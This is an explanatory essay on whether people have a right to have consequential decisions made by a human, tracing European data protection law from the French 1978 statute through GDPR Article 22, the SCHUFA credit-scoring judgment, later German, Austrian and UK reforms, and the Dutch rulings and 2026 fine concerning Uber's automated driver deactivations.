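# Is there a right to have consequential decisions made by a human?

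## What a right to a human decision would be

A right to a human decision is a person's claim to have a human being, and not only a machine, make or review a decision about them. The debate concerns consequential decisions, which change someone's legal position or affect them about as seriously, such as refusing a loan, dismissing an employee or imposing a prison sentence. French law has contained a right of this kind since 1978 and European Union law since 1995. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq saw American law moving in the same direction, especially in criminal justice, but noted that no jurisdiction had defined precisely what the right entails.

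Suppose someone applies for a loan on a bank's website. Software compares her income, debts and payment history with those of past borrowers, puts her risk of default above the bank's limit, and turns her down within seconds. No employee looks at the file. Suppose also that the refusal is correct, in that the data are accurate, the bank followed its own lending policy, and a careful loan officer would have refused her too. If she is entitled only to a correct result, the bank owes her nothing more, and human involvement matters only as a way of getting more results right. A right to a human decision that is more than a way to improve accuracy has to give her a claim even though the refusal was correct.

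Those who defend such a right appeal to different grounds:

- Accuracy: a person may catch mistakes that the software makes, or notice something that the data leave out.
- Contestability: the applicant needs a real ability to challenge the refusal and have it changed, and that may take a human being on the other side.
- Individual judgment: the decision should turn on her own circumstances and not on how people who resemble her have behaved.
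- Answerability and reciprocity: whoever decides should be able to defend the reasons and take responsibility for them, and should be open to judgment in the same way.
- Dignity and recognition: leaving her case to a machine alone may fail to treat her as a person, whatever the result.

Improvements in software most directly weaken the argument that humans decide more accurately. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, ask why European law should restrict automated decisions if they are quicker and more accurate than human ones. They look for the answer in the constitutional values of human dignity, the rule of law and due process.

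### The forms the right can take

The loan applicant could hold four quite different rights under the same name.

A ban on decisions by machine alone puts a duty on the company, court or authority responsible for the decision. A bank, for example, must have a person decide each loan application, whether or not the applicant asks for this. Under the strictest form of the ban, the applicant cannot waive the requirement, even if she would rather have an instant answer than wait a week for a loan officer.

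Under an opt-out, the software may decide unless the applicant objects, and then a person takes over. This respects the many people who do not mind software deciding. But it protects only those who know that software will handle their application, and protects them poorly if objecting means a longer wait or a worse offer.

The right could instead require a human check before the decision takes effect. An employee would examine the software's recommendation before the bank sends the letter. Every applicant would get the check without asking, and nobody would have to live with a wrong refusal while waiting for a review. The check's value depends on what the employee does, and someone who confirms several hundred recommendations a day adds little more than a signature.

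Under a right to a human appeal, the refusal takes effect at once, but the applicant can ask a person to reconsider it. The bank needs staff only for disputed cases, and the reviewer can hear her side, which an employee checking files in advance may never do. This disadvantages applicants who need the money now, and those who never complain and so never have a person look at their case.

Lawmakers can combine these forms, and the distinctions between them can be unclear. A ban on decisions by machine alone requires some human participation, so its effect depends on how much participation the law demands. If a glance at the screen is enough, the ban amounts to requiring a minimal human check.

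### Legal and moral rights, absolute and qualified ones

A legal right exists because a legislature or a court created it, and it applies only where that law does. The applicant has one if she lives in the EU and may have none elsewhere. A moral right would be hers regardless of the law. It would give lawmakers a reason to enact a rule, and if they had not, she would still have a moral complaint against the bank.

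Neither a legal nor a moral right to a human decision implies the other. A parliament might require human decisions purely as a precaution against immature technology, and repeal the requirement once the technology improved, without anyone supposing that applicants had a moral claim to them. There might also be a moral right that the law is wise not to enforce, because enforcement would be too costly or too clumsy. So European law's restrictions on automated refusals do not show that such refusals wrong anybody.

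Rights of either kind also differ in strength. An absolute right would hold against every competing consideration, so the bank could not deny the applicant a human decision because human decisions are slow and expensive, or even because they produce more mistaken refusals. A right that can be outweighed gives way to a good enough reason, but the bank must have such a reason, and may owe the applicant something in place of a human decision, such as an explanation or an appeal. The political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat defends a "qualified right" of this sort in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*.

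European lawmakers also chose a limited right. The EU's main law on personal data is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The lawmakers wrote in its preamble that the right to data protection "is not an absolute right". Article 23 allows the EU or a member state to pass legislation restricting the GDPR's rights, including the one on automated decisions. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and serve a listed purpose, such as national security, the prosecution of crime or taxation.

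### From the French law of 1978 to the directive of 1995

European data protection law arose in response to the computerised data banks of the 1960s and 1970s, but most of its early texts contained no rule on automated decisions. Neither the OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980 nor the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 had one. Celeste and De Gregorio trace the rule to a single country.

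In 1976 the French government under Jacques Chirac backed a bill on computing and freedoms. Article 2 would have barred courts and public authorities from basing any decision that assessed human behaviour on automated processing alone. Article 3 would have given everyone the right to know and contest the data and logic that such processing used against them. A parliamentary law committee reworked the bill, and the resulting 1978 law, the *loi informatique et libertés*, contained two bans. Courts could not base a decision assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality, even if the judge also relied on other material. The ban for public authorities and private bodies, including banks, was narrower and covered only decisions based solely on such processing.

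The committee explained the stricter treatment of courts in a 1977 report. It wanted to preserve the character of a judicial decision as "certainly fallible, but essentially human", and it held that human beings should not escape the responsibility of judging one another. These reasons do not depend on accuracy, since the committee wanted human judges even though it expected them to make mistakes.

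The EU adopted the French idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which member states had to write into their own laws. Article 15 gave every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. It covered decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected the person, where the processing was meant to evaluate something personal, such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Article 15 dropped the French distinction between courts and other decision-makers and applied the same test of effect to all of them. France kept its stricter rule for judges and still has it.

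The European Commission had defended the proposal in 1990 on different grounds from the French committee's. It argued that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose the capacity to influence powerful institutions that decide on their "data shadow" alone. This argument about participation applies to a bank or a welfare office at least as well as to a court.

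### Why European lawmakers spoke of dignity

The United States also had computers, credit scoring and privacy statutes, but it did not adopt a general rule like Article 15. In *The right to a human in the loop*, Meg Leta Jones (2017) explains the difference by comparing how Europe and the United States made their privacy and data protection law. European lawmakers provided a right to a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in an otherwise automated process, to protect the dignity of the people whose data is processed. American law encouraged full automation because it treated the computer as a source of fairness and objectivity. On Jones's account, a loan decision made without any employee looking at the file could therefore offend the applicant's dignity in European legal culture, while American legal culture could find the lack of human involvement reassuring.

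Other European law is consistent with this account. The constitution of the German city-state of Bremen places human beings above technology and machines. In 1983 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law and recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which it derived from the right to personality together with the protection of human dignity. But Celeste and De Gregorio point out that the ruling concerned the collection and sharing of data, not automated decisions. The Commission's 1990 argument, as they quote it, concerned influence rather than dignity. Dignity seems to have been a background idea that made the rule feel natural to European lawmakers, rather than a reason they all gave. This history can explain why Europeans came to believe that dignity calls for a human decision-maker, but it can't show that they were right.

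### What Article 22 provides

The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Its Article 22 largely repeats the directive's Article 15. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) calls the loan applicant the "data subject" and the bank the "controller".

Article 22(1) gives the data subject a "right not to be subject" to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Dan Cooper and three other lawyers at the firm Covington, writing in Privacy Laws & Business (2025), use speeding fines to show how profiling differs from automated decision-making. A fine based only on a camera's evidence is an automated decision but not necessarily profiling, whereas tracking someone's driving over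 time would involve profiling. Article 22 therefore reaches further than the 1995 directive, whose wording covered only processing that evaluated the person.

Cooper and colleagues count a decision as having legal effects if it touches a person's legal status, entitlements or contractual rights, and they give online credit applications as an example of a similarly significant effect. Paragraph 1 therefore covers the refused applicant if software alone made the decision. "Solely" is hard to apply because the lawyers take it to mean that no person was meaningfully involved, and courts must work out how much a person has to do to meet that standard. Courts have also had to work out whether a credit score is already a "decision".

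It is also unclear whether a "right not to be subject" to an automated decision means that the bank must not make one or that the applicant may object when it does. Under the second reading, an automated refusal would be lawful until she complained. Celeste and De Gregorio read paragraph 1 as a general prohibition. So does Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which advises the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that such processing is allowed only under the listed exceptions.

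Paragraph 2 contains those exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if:

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises it and also lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the data subject has given explicit consent.

The bank would probably rely on the contract or on consent. To rely on the contract, it would have to show that automation is necessary for it, not just convenient. Cooper and colleagues add that a company's "legitimate interests", which justify much other data processing under the GDPR, are not a further exception here.

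If the bank relies on contract or consent, paragraph 3 entitles the applicant, at a minimum, to obtain human intervention from the bank, express her point of view and contest the decision. The paragraph does not specify what the person who intervenes must know, how long they must spend on the case, or whether they must have the power to grant the loan. These minimum rights do not apply to decisions that a statute authorises. The statute sets the safeguards for those decisions, so a benefits claimant might have a weaker claim to human intervention than a bank customer.

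Recital 71, in the preamble, adds an explanation of the decision to the list of safeguards and states that such decisions should not be made about children. Article 22 includes neither point, and recitals guide interpretation but are not legally binding on their own.

Paragraph 4 restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health. Even where an exception applies, a solely automated decision may not be based on these data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in both cases. Articles 13 to 15 separately require the bank to tell the applicant that it makes automated decisions of this kind and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

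Article 22 thus combines two forms of the right, a ban on solely automated decisions and, where an exception lifts the ban, an appeal to a human. What the applicant is entitled to depends on facts she may not be able to find out. If an employee seriously considered her file before the refusal, the decision was not solely automated and Article 22 gives her nothing. If no one did but the bank can rely on an exception, she can ask for a person to review the decision afterwards. The bank was wrong to let the software decide only if no one considered her file and no exception applies.

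The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new statutory test refers expressly to "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 22A*). The EU article contains no such guidance.

The EU's wording may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize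 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports amendments on AI training, sensitive data and cookies and mentions none to Article 22, but a news summary could leave one out. Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. The 2016 wording applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

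## A credit score in Germany: what counts as a decision

In July 2018 a woman in Germany applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. TeamBank obtained her credit score, 85.96 per cent, from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. It classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. Yet the woman had kept up her mortgage payments, and SCHUFA had no record of missed payments, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

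SCHUFA is a private company that holds records on 67.9 million people and handles about 320,000 inquiries a day. Its scores estimate how likely someone is to do a particular thing, such as repay a loan. To produce a score, SCHUFA assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did.

The woman, whom the court papers call OQ, asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method. It would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded this information as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

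If SCHUFA was right, Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to its scoring. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether producing a credit score can itself be a decision.

### Why the Court called the score a decision

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that a credit score can itself count as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court took three conditions from Article 22(1) of the GDPR. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.

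The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court pointed out that Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts that change her legal position, and that under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. This is the weakest step in the judgment, because the passages the Court relied on describe the effects a decision must have, and something can have significant effects without being a decision, as when an accidental power cut ruins a business.

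The Court easily found the automation condition met, since all sides agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. It applied this condition to SCHUFA's calculation, not to what happened at the bank. Even if a loan officer at TeamBank had opened every file, the scoring would still have been automated. Her work would have been relevant only to how strongly the bank relied on the score.

The Court accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the applicant's score is too low. The score therefore affected applicants significantly, even though SCHUFA itself did not refuse any loans. Producing a score is itself a decision when the score "plays a determining role" in the granting of credit.

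The Court supported this reading by pointing to the gaps in protection that would exist without it. If the score were only preparation and the bank alone decided, OQ could demand an explanation of the automated logic only from the bank, which generally does not have that information. SCHUFA has the information but would not have to give it to her, because it would not have made the decision. Article 22's ban and safeguards would not apply to the scoring either, so companies could avoid them by dividing the work between two firms.

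That argument shows that somebody should have to explain the score, but not quite that the score is a decision, because a legislature could require credit agencies to explain their scores whatever the law called them. A better argument for the Court's conclusion starts from which step in the process depended on facts about OQ herself. People at a bank may choose the score below which it refuses loans, but that policy covers all applicants, and applying it to one of them takes no judgment. If the bank always follows the score, facts about the individual affect the result only through the agency's calculation. A right to a human decision that did not cover the calculation would be easy to satisfy, since the bank could employ a clerk to read the score and sign the letter.

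### A ban that applies without an objection

The judgment also settled whether Article 22 forbids automated decisions or only lets people object to them. The Court held that Article 22(1) "lays down a prohibition in principle" and that nobody has to invoke it individually. Most scholars and the advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities had already read it as a ban (Mike, 2026, *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*), while a minority had read it as a right that each person must exercise.

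The article can be read as a ban even though it uses the word "right". A person's right not to have the police search her home without a warrant, for example, binds the police whether or not she objects. The practical case for a ban is also strong. Mike points out that a duty to object would fall hardest on the people least able to handle it. The drawback of a ban is that even someone who is happy with an automated decision can get one only if the company can bring it under one of the exceptions.

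SCHUFA's scoring therefore also needed an exception to the ban. The Wiesbaden court considered whether German law supplied one, but the relevant paragraph of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act regulated only the use of scores, not their production. The EU judges left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the paragraph supplied a valid exception. They added that if it did not, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of the ban.

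They also extended the minimum rights in Article 22(3), including human intervention, to decisions that national law authorises. A benefits claimant therefore has a stronger case for human intervention than the article's wording alone would provide.

### Two lenders and one score

How strongly must a lender rely on a credit score for the score itself to count as a decision by the agency? Two hypothetical lenders buy the same score from SCHUFA, and each has 1,000 low-scoring applicants. Lender A refuses all of them, while Lender B refuses 800 and lends to the other 200 despite their scores.

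Lender A clearly draws strongly on the score. Lender B is harder to classify. Its refusal rate of 80 per cent is not "almost all cases", but the Court used that phrase to describe the facts before it and did not set a threshold.

The refusal rate also means little until we compare it with the rate for applicants with good scores. If Lender B lends only to people with very high incomes, it might refuse 75 per cent of good scorers too, and a low score would then add only five percentage points to the chance of refusal. If it refuses only 5 per cent of good scorers with similar incomes and debts, a low score raises the chance from 5 to 80 per cent, and it would be hard to deny that Lender B draws strongly on the score.

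How Lender B chooses the 200 also matters. An employee might read every file, look at payslips and savings, and lend where the score seems misleading. The score would then be one piece of evidence among several, unless she followed it out of habit. But Lender B might instead reconsider only the applicants who complain, in which case the score settled every application at first and the 200 are successful appeals. Or a second program might approve anyone with enough savings, without a person considering any of the files. Lender B overrides a fifth of low scores in all three versions, but only the first gives good reason to say that the score was not decisive.

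Under the Court's test, whether SCHUFA makes a decision depends on what another company's staff do with the score. SCHUFA may perform the same calculation for both lenders, yet make a decision about Lender A's applicants and perhaps none about Lender B's. Within two weeks of the judgment, Hoffmann (2023) observed in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that the Court had left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

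### The split among German courts

German courts have since disagreed over this. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reviews rulings from 2024 and 2025. The regional court in Leipzig required only an abstract risk that lenders would treat the score as decisive, which would cover applicants to both imaginary lenders. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that scores are decisive unless SCHUFA proves otherwise, and awarded the claimant 3,000 euros. The regional court in Bamberg relied on letters from banks and on the fact that lenders pay for the scores. It held that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal, and awarded 1,000 euros. SCHUFA said it would appeal all three judgments.

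Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich have required much more of claimants, who must show with specific evidence that the score determined the decision in their own case. The courts note that the EU judges presumed nothing about banks in general, and that German banking law requires lenders to consider factors such as income and assets.

The higher courts are right that the EU judgment contains no general presumption, but their approach brings back the gap that the judgment was meant to close. One of Lender B's 800 refused applicants would have to prove how the bank used her score, and the evidence is in the bank's files. The consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband has proposed that the law treat scores as decisive in principle for any company that uses them. That would help applicants, but if lenders could not rebut it, the care taken by Lender B's employee would make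 no legal difference. Bayreuth's rebuttable presumption avoids both problems in theory, but in practice the defendant has been SCHUFA, which would need its customers' help to show how they lend.

OQ's case went back to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which ruled on 19 November 2025. TeamBank had argued that the score was one factor among many, alongside income and existing debts. The court found that TeamBank still relied on the score strongly enough for it to count as a decision, PPC Land reports. TeamBank requested a score for every application. The scorecard was designed specially for EasyCredit because standard scores were poor at predicting defaults among its riskier borrowers, so TeamBank presumably gave the score considerable weight.

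The court told the Hessian regulator to make SCHUFA explain the score, rank the factors by influence and say why 85.96 per cent counted as high risk. It relied partly on a later EU judgment about explanations, which involved the credit agency Dun and Bradstreet. The ruling was open to appeal. More than seven years after being refused the loan, OQ had won a claim to an explanation but not a new decision.

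In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority applied the EU ruling to a case involving an energy supplier and one of its customers. The supplier confirmed the customer's online application, then rejected it within about a minute. According to datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection. The score from the agency KSV1870 had been a decisive criterion, so Article 22 applied to the agency as well as the supplier. The authority barred KSV1870 from scoring the customer for automated decisions without consent.

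### Germany's new exception for scoring

German lawmakers responded to the 2023 judgment with a new Paragraph 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026. As an exception to the ban in Article 22, it lets companies create and use scores that predict a person's behaviour, including her ability and willingness to pay. But the scores may not draw on age, sex, name, address, social network data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or specially protected data such as health data. Companies may not score children.

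On request, the scoring company must disclose the data and criteria it used, the weight of the most influential ones, how informative the score is, and who received it. The affected person may also contest a decision based on a score, state her view, and have a human decide.

So Germany has largely replaced a ban with an appeal to a human. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee estimated the cost of these appeals in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). It expected eight million requests a year, of which 5 per cent would not bring a positive report, and assumed that 5 per cent of those people would object, making 20,000 challenges. The committee allowed 15 minutes for each at 34 euros an hour, or 170,000 euros a year. Those 15 minutes include gathering the data and writing the reply, which leaves little time to reconsider the case.

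The committee also specified that people hold these rights against each company for that company's own decisions. OQ could therefore ask the bank for a human decision on the loan. If the score was decisive, she could apparently also ask SCHUFA for a human decision on the score, so the dispute about decisive scores still matters in Germany.

A human at SCHUFA has little to decide about a score. An employee can correct a wrong entry and run the calculation again, but with correct data the same method gives the same number. An employee who replaced 85.96 with 93 because OQ seemed reliable would no longer be reporting the statistical estimate that the lender had paid for. A loan officer at the bank does have a real choice, because two reasonable officers can disagree about whether to lend at a given risk. This is perhaps the best argument for SCHUFA's original position, although the law can still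 treat a score as a decision in order to impose duties on the agency.

The opposition party AfD raised a different objection in committee. It argued that the restrictions would achieve little because explicit consent remains a separate exception, and borrowers who want better terms would let companies use the forbidden data. This is plausible for applicants with good finances and few alternatives, though the GDPR requires consent to be freely given.

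SCHUFA changed its method before the new law took effect. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, dates the new score to 17 March 2026. It uses twelve criteria, down from more than 250 possible factors, and SCHUFA had announced that consumers would be able to add up their own points. That makes mistakes easier to find but does not affect whether the score is a decision, because the Court's test depends on how lenders use a score.

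### When a shop refuses to send an invoice

Now that a score can count as a decision, attention has moved to how serious its effects must be. The Austrian consumer association VKI is suing Universal Versand, a mail-order company that lets customers pay by invoice or in instalments if it trusts them to pay. Other customers must use a credit card or PayPal, but the company never rejects their orders.

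The Oberster Gerichtshof's *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2025), the Austrian supreme court's request to the EU court for a ruling, describes how a company handles new customers who ask to pay later. Its system automatically queries a credit agency and refuses anyone the agency does not know. Other customers are rated green, yellow or red. Green means acceptance and red means refusal, while yellow sends the order to an employee, who looks at the database and decides. The company's own ratings of default risk draw on data such as address, age and the goods ordered, and its privacy notice states that customers with a paid email service default less often than those with a free one.

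The lower courts ruled for the company because customers still had reasonable ways to pay. The supreme court is inclined to agree but sees a difficulty, because buying in instalments is a form of credit and the EU judges in SCHUFA treated a refusal of credit as significant. Having to pay by card is only less convenient for a customer with 650 euros to spend, but a customer who needs a washing machine and has 50 euros cannot buy one without instalments. The average order is worth 650 euros and about 31 per cent of orders use instalments, so there are probably many customers in the second position.

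Mike proposes a distinction that might help here. Not being selected in a single transaction is usually not significant enough for Article 22, but an assessment that changes a person's standing in a system, and so her future opportunities, is. Under this distinction, a red rating that applied only to one order would not be significant enough, but it would be if it also applied to the customer's next order or to her orders from other shops. However, the distinction doesn't account for poverty, which can make even a single refusal serious.

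If Article 22 does apply, the company relies on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. The supreme court asks whether the automation itself must be necessary or only some decision about creditworthiness. It favours the first, stricter reading, under which it would matter whether people could do the work with reasonable effort. The appeal court had said they could not, in practice, because there were 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month.

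Those figures make human checks expensive but possible. About 90 per cent of the orders are paid by invoice or instalments, or some 45,000 to 54,000 a month. If each check took five minutes, the company would need roughly 25 to 30 full-time employees. It already has people checking the yellow cases. The customers' wish for an immediate answer is a better argument for automation, since no realistic number of employees could respond to every order within seconds.

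The supreme court also doubts that it is necessary to refuse everyone the agency doesn't know, because the company could first assess them on the details in their order. The case, C-568/25, is pending.

### Lawmakers loosen the ban

Britain has gone further than Germany in allowing automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Articles 22A to 22D to the UK GDPR, and they have been in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines which decisions the rules cover, and Article 22B keeps a ban mainly for those that use specially protected data, such as health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions, a company can let software decide alone on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing data, including its own legitimate interests. Article 22C then requires the company to inform the affected person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention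 and contest the result.

A bank could thus lawfully refuse a British applicant in OQ's position by automated means, without her consent and without showing that automation was necessary. She would have a right to human intervention only after the decision. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them, because the EU court issued it after the UK left. Under Article 22D, the government can specify by regulation which kinds of decision count as significant. A minister could therefore decide for Britain the question about payment options that Austria has sent to the EU's judges.

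The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would reword Article 22 as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a way to cut companies' compliance costs. The Commission's version would allow solely automated decisions only in three situations, the same as the present exceptions.

A ban with three exceptions logically allows the same things as a permission limited to three cases, but the new form could influence judges, who tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously. The change to the wording on contracts is more definite. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would answer the Austrian court's question in favour of Universal Versand, and the number of employees needed to check orders by hand would no longer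 matter. The proposal does not change the word "decision", so SCHUFA's scores would still count as decisions where lenders draw strongly on them.

The member states seem less keen on the change. The best available evidence of their view on Article 22 is still the first compromise draft, which appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi. Their agreed position of October 2026 (ST 14756/2026) keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White, and so departs from the Commission on at least one other central point. Parliament's position is still to come, so the EU's judges may rule on Universal Versand under the 2016 wording before the negotiations finish.

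## Drivers removed by Uber and Ola: what counts as human involvement

SCHUFA's scoring involved no people, so the EU's judges did not have to say how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Dutch courts faced that question in a dispute between Uber and four drivers. Uber uses software to flag possible fraud by drivers and deactivates some of their accounts, which cuts them off from work through the app. Uber said its employees made these decisions. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it for three of the four drivers in 2023, even though the reviewers and procedure were the same.

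### The rulings of March 2021

Uber and its competitor Ola run apps that connect passengers with drivers. A group of drivers, most of them from Britain, sued both companies in Amsterdam with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). They wanted to know how the companies' software managed them. Article 15 of the GDPR would entitle them to an explanation of the software's logic if Article 22 covered its decisions.

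The case against Ola was simpler, because its software financially penalised drivers for rides it classed as invalid, without any employee taking part. The court held that these penalties affected drivers significantly, since they interfered with the drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola, and ordered the company to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote that they knew of no earlier order of this kind by a European court. The drivers had less success with the systems that assigned trips, looked for irregularities and profiled each driver's earnings, because the court found no proof that these affected them significantly enough.

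Four drivers brought a separate case about deactivation. Uber told the court that its software only flagged possible fraud. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and could deactivate an account only if two of its employees agreed. The court concluded that people had been meaningfully involved, so the drivers had no right to an explanation of the software.

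The court did not find out whether anyone had followed this procedure for these four drivers. Under Dutch civil procedure, uncontested statements count as proven, and Gellert and colleagues report that the drivers did not contest Uber's description of its team. A few weeks earlier, Uber had left claims uncontested by failing to appear in a case that the ADCU had brought for six other drivers, and the court ruled by default that their dismissals were solely automated. Both judgments are therefore little evidence of what Uber's reviewers did. In the default judgment, the court ordered Uber to reinstate the six drivers and pay them 150,000 euros in fines and compensation, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). Uber said that it had not known about the case because the union's lawyers had not followed the proper procedure.

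The drivers' organisations objected that the March rulings made drivers prove that a decision was automated before they could demand information about it (Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*). German loan applicants face the same problem when they have to prove how a bank used their score, because the company holds the evidence.

### Why the appeal court disagreed about the same reviewers

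On appeal, the four drivers argued that no person had been meaningfully involved. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber again described a two-stage process in which software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of the risk team then made the final decision. Their protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud.

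The Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023 that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" in the cases of three drivers. Several things counted against the company:

- Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had (TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*).
- It did not explain how they had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.
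- It offered no examples or figures of drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary block, before deciding whether to make the block permanent (WageIndicator's *April 2023*).
- Its messages to the drivers were general and did not mention any specific conduct. Uber's own privacy statement also described the deactivation of users for fraud as an automated decision, as Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, notes.

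The fourth driver lost because the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. Uber's message had described the behaviour that led to the deactivation, and Uber said, without being contradicted, that an employee had interviewed the driver beforehand.

The two courts differed mainly over evidence. The District Court accepted an uncontested description of how the team was supposed to work, while the Court of Appeal wanted some indication that the team had worked that way in each driver's case. The Court of Appeal's approach is better because, if two employees investigated a driver, Uber should be able to produce their notes easily.

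Some of the appeal court's reasons are weaker than others. The judges mentioned that the risk team worked in Kraków, but distance matters little if the reviewers can see the trip data and telephone the driver. The lack of an interview isn't conclusive either, because a reviewer might compare a route with a map of road closures and reach her own decision without speaking to anyone. Article 22(3) treats the opportunity to express a view as a safeguard for solely automated decisions, so being heard can't be the same as having a human decide. An interview is still good evidence of human involvement, because it can bring in facts that the software doesn't have. For example, the data might show that a driver cancelled six rides in an hour, but not that the passengers had asked her to.

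Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", which in its view included meaningful human review. It pointed out that the lower court had agreed with it, and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### What the drivers could find out

The Court of Appeal ruled on the other cases the same day and again went further than the District Court. It ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to set fares and allocate work. The judges reasoned that Uber's pricing system applied to every ride and so determined a driver's income through a series of decisions, even though one fare may not matter much. Ola had to explain its earnings profiles and its "fraud probability scores". The court held that neither company could withhold all of this information as a trade secret.

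But the judges also limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading because software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020 and granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, if an employee is involved, the driver loses both the protection of Article 22 and the right under Article 15 to learn how the software works. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar incentive in Britain, where a company may escape the new statutory safeguards by including a person in the process, and the law does not define what makes that person's involvement meaningful.

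Uber's response to the appeal ruling shows how a company can use human review to avoid explaining its software. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not complied with the order in two drivers' cases. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, by the union ADCU, the company had given the drivers more information about the human review but none about the solely automated part. It again argued that the decision had not been automated. The court set the penalties at 584,000 euros, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of non-compliance.

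### The fine of 2026

In 2020 the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme made a separate complaint to CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of drivers whose accounts Uber had blocked. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch authority decided to fine Uber 824,990,000 euros, the second-largest fine under the GDPR at the time.

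According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, there were 171 complainants, and the events took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers when they detected signs of fraud or when customer ratings were too low. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The Dutch authority found that Uber had breached the ban in Article 22, and also Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about automated decision-making. The authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

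The authority found no human involvement in these deactivations, so the reviewers in Kraków did not settle the matter here. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". In the fraud cases, a driver could be blocked first and investigated later. Even if two employees then examined the file carefully, the driver had already lost income because of a decision no person had made. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said these decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

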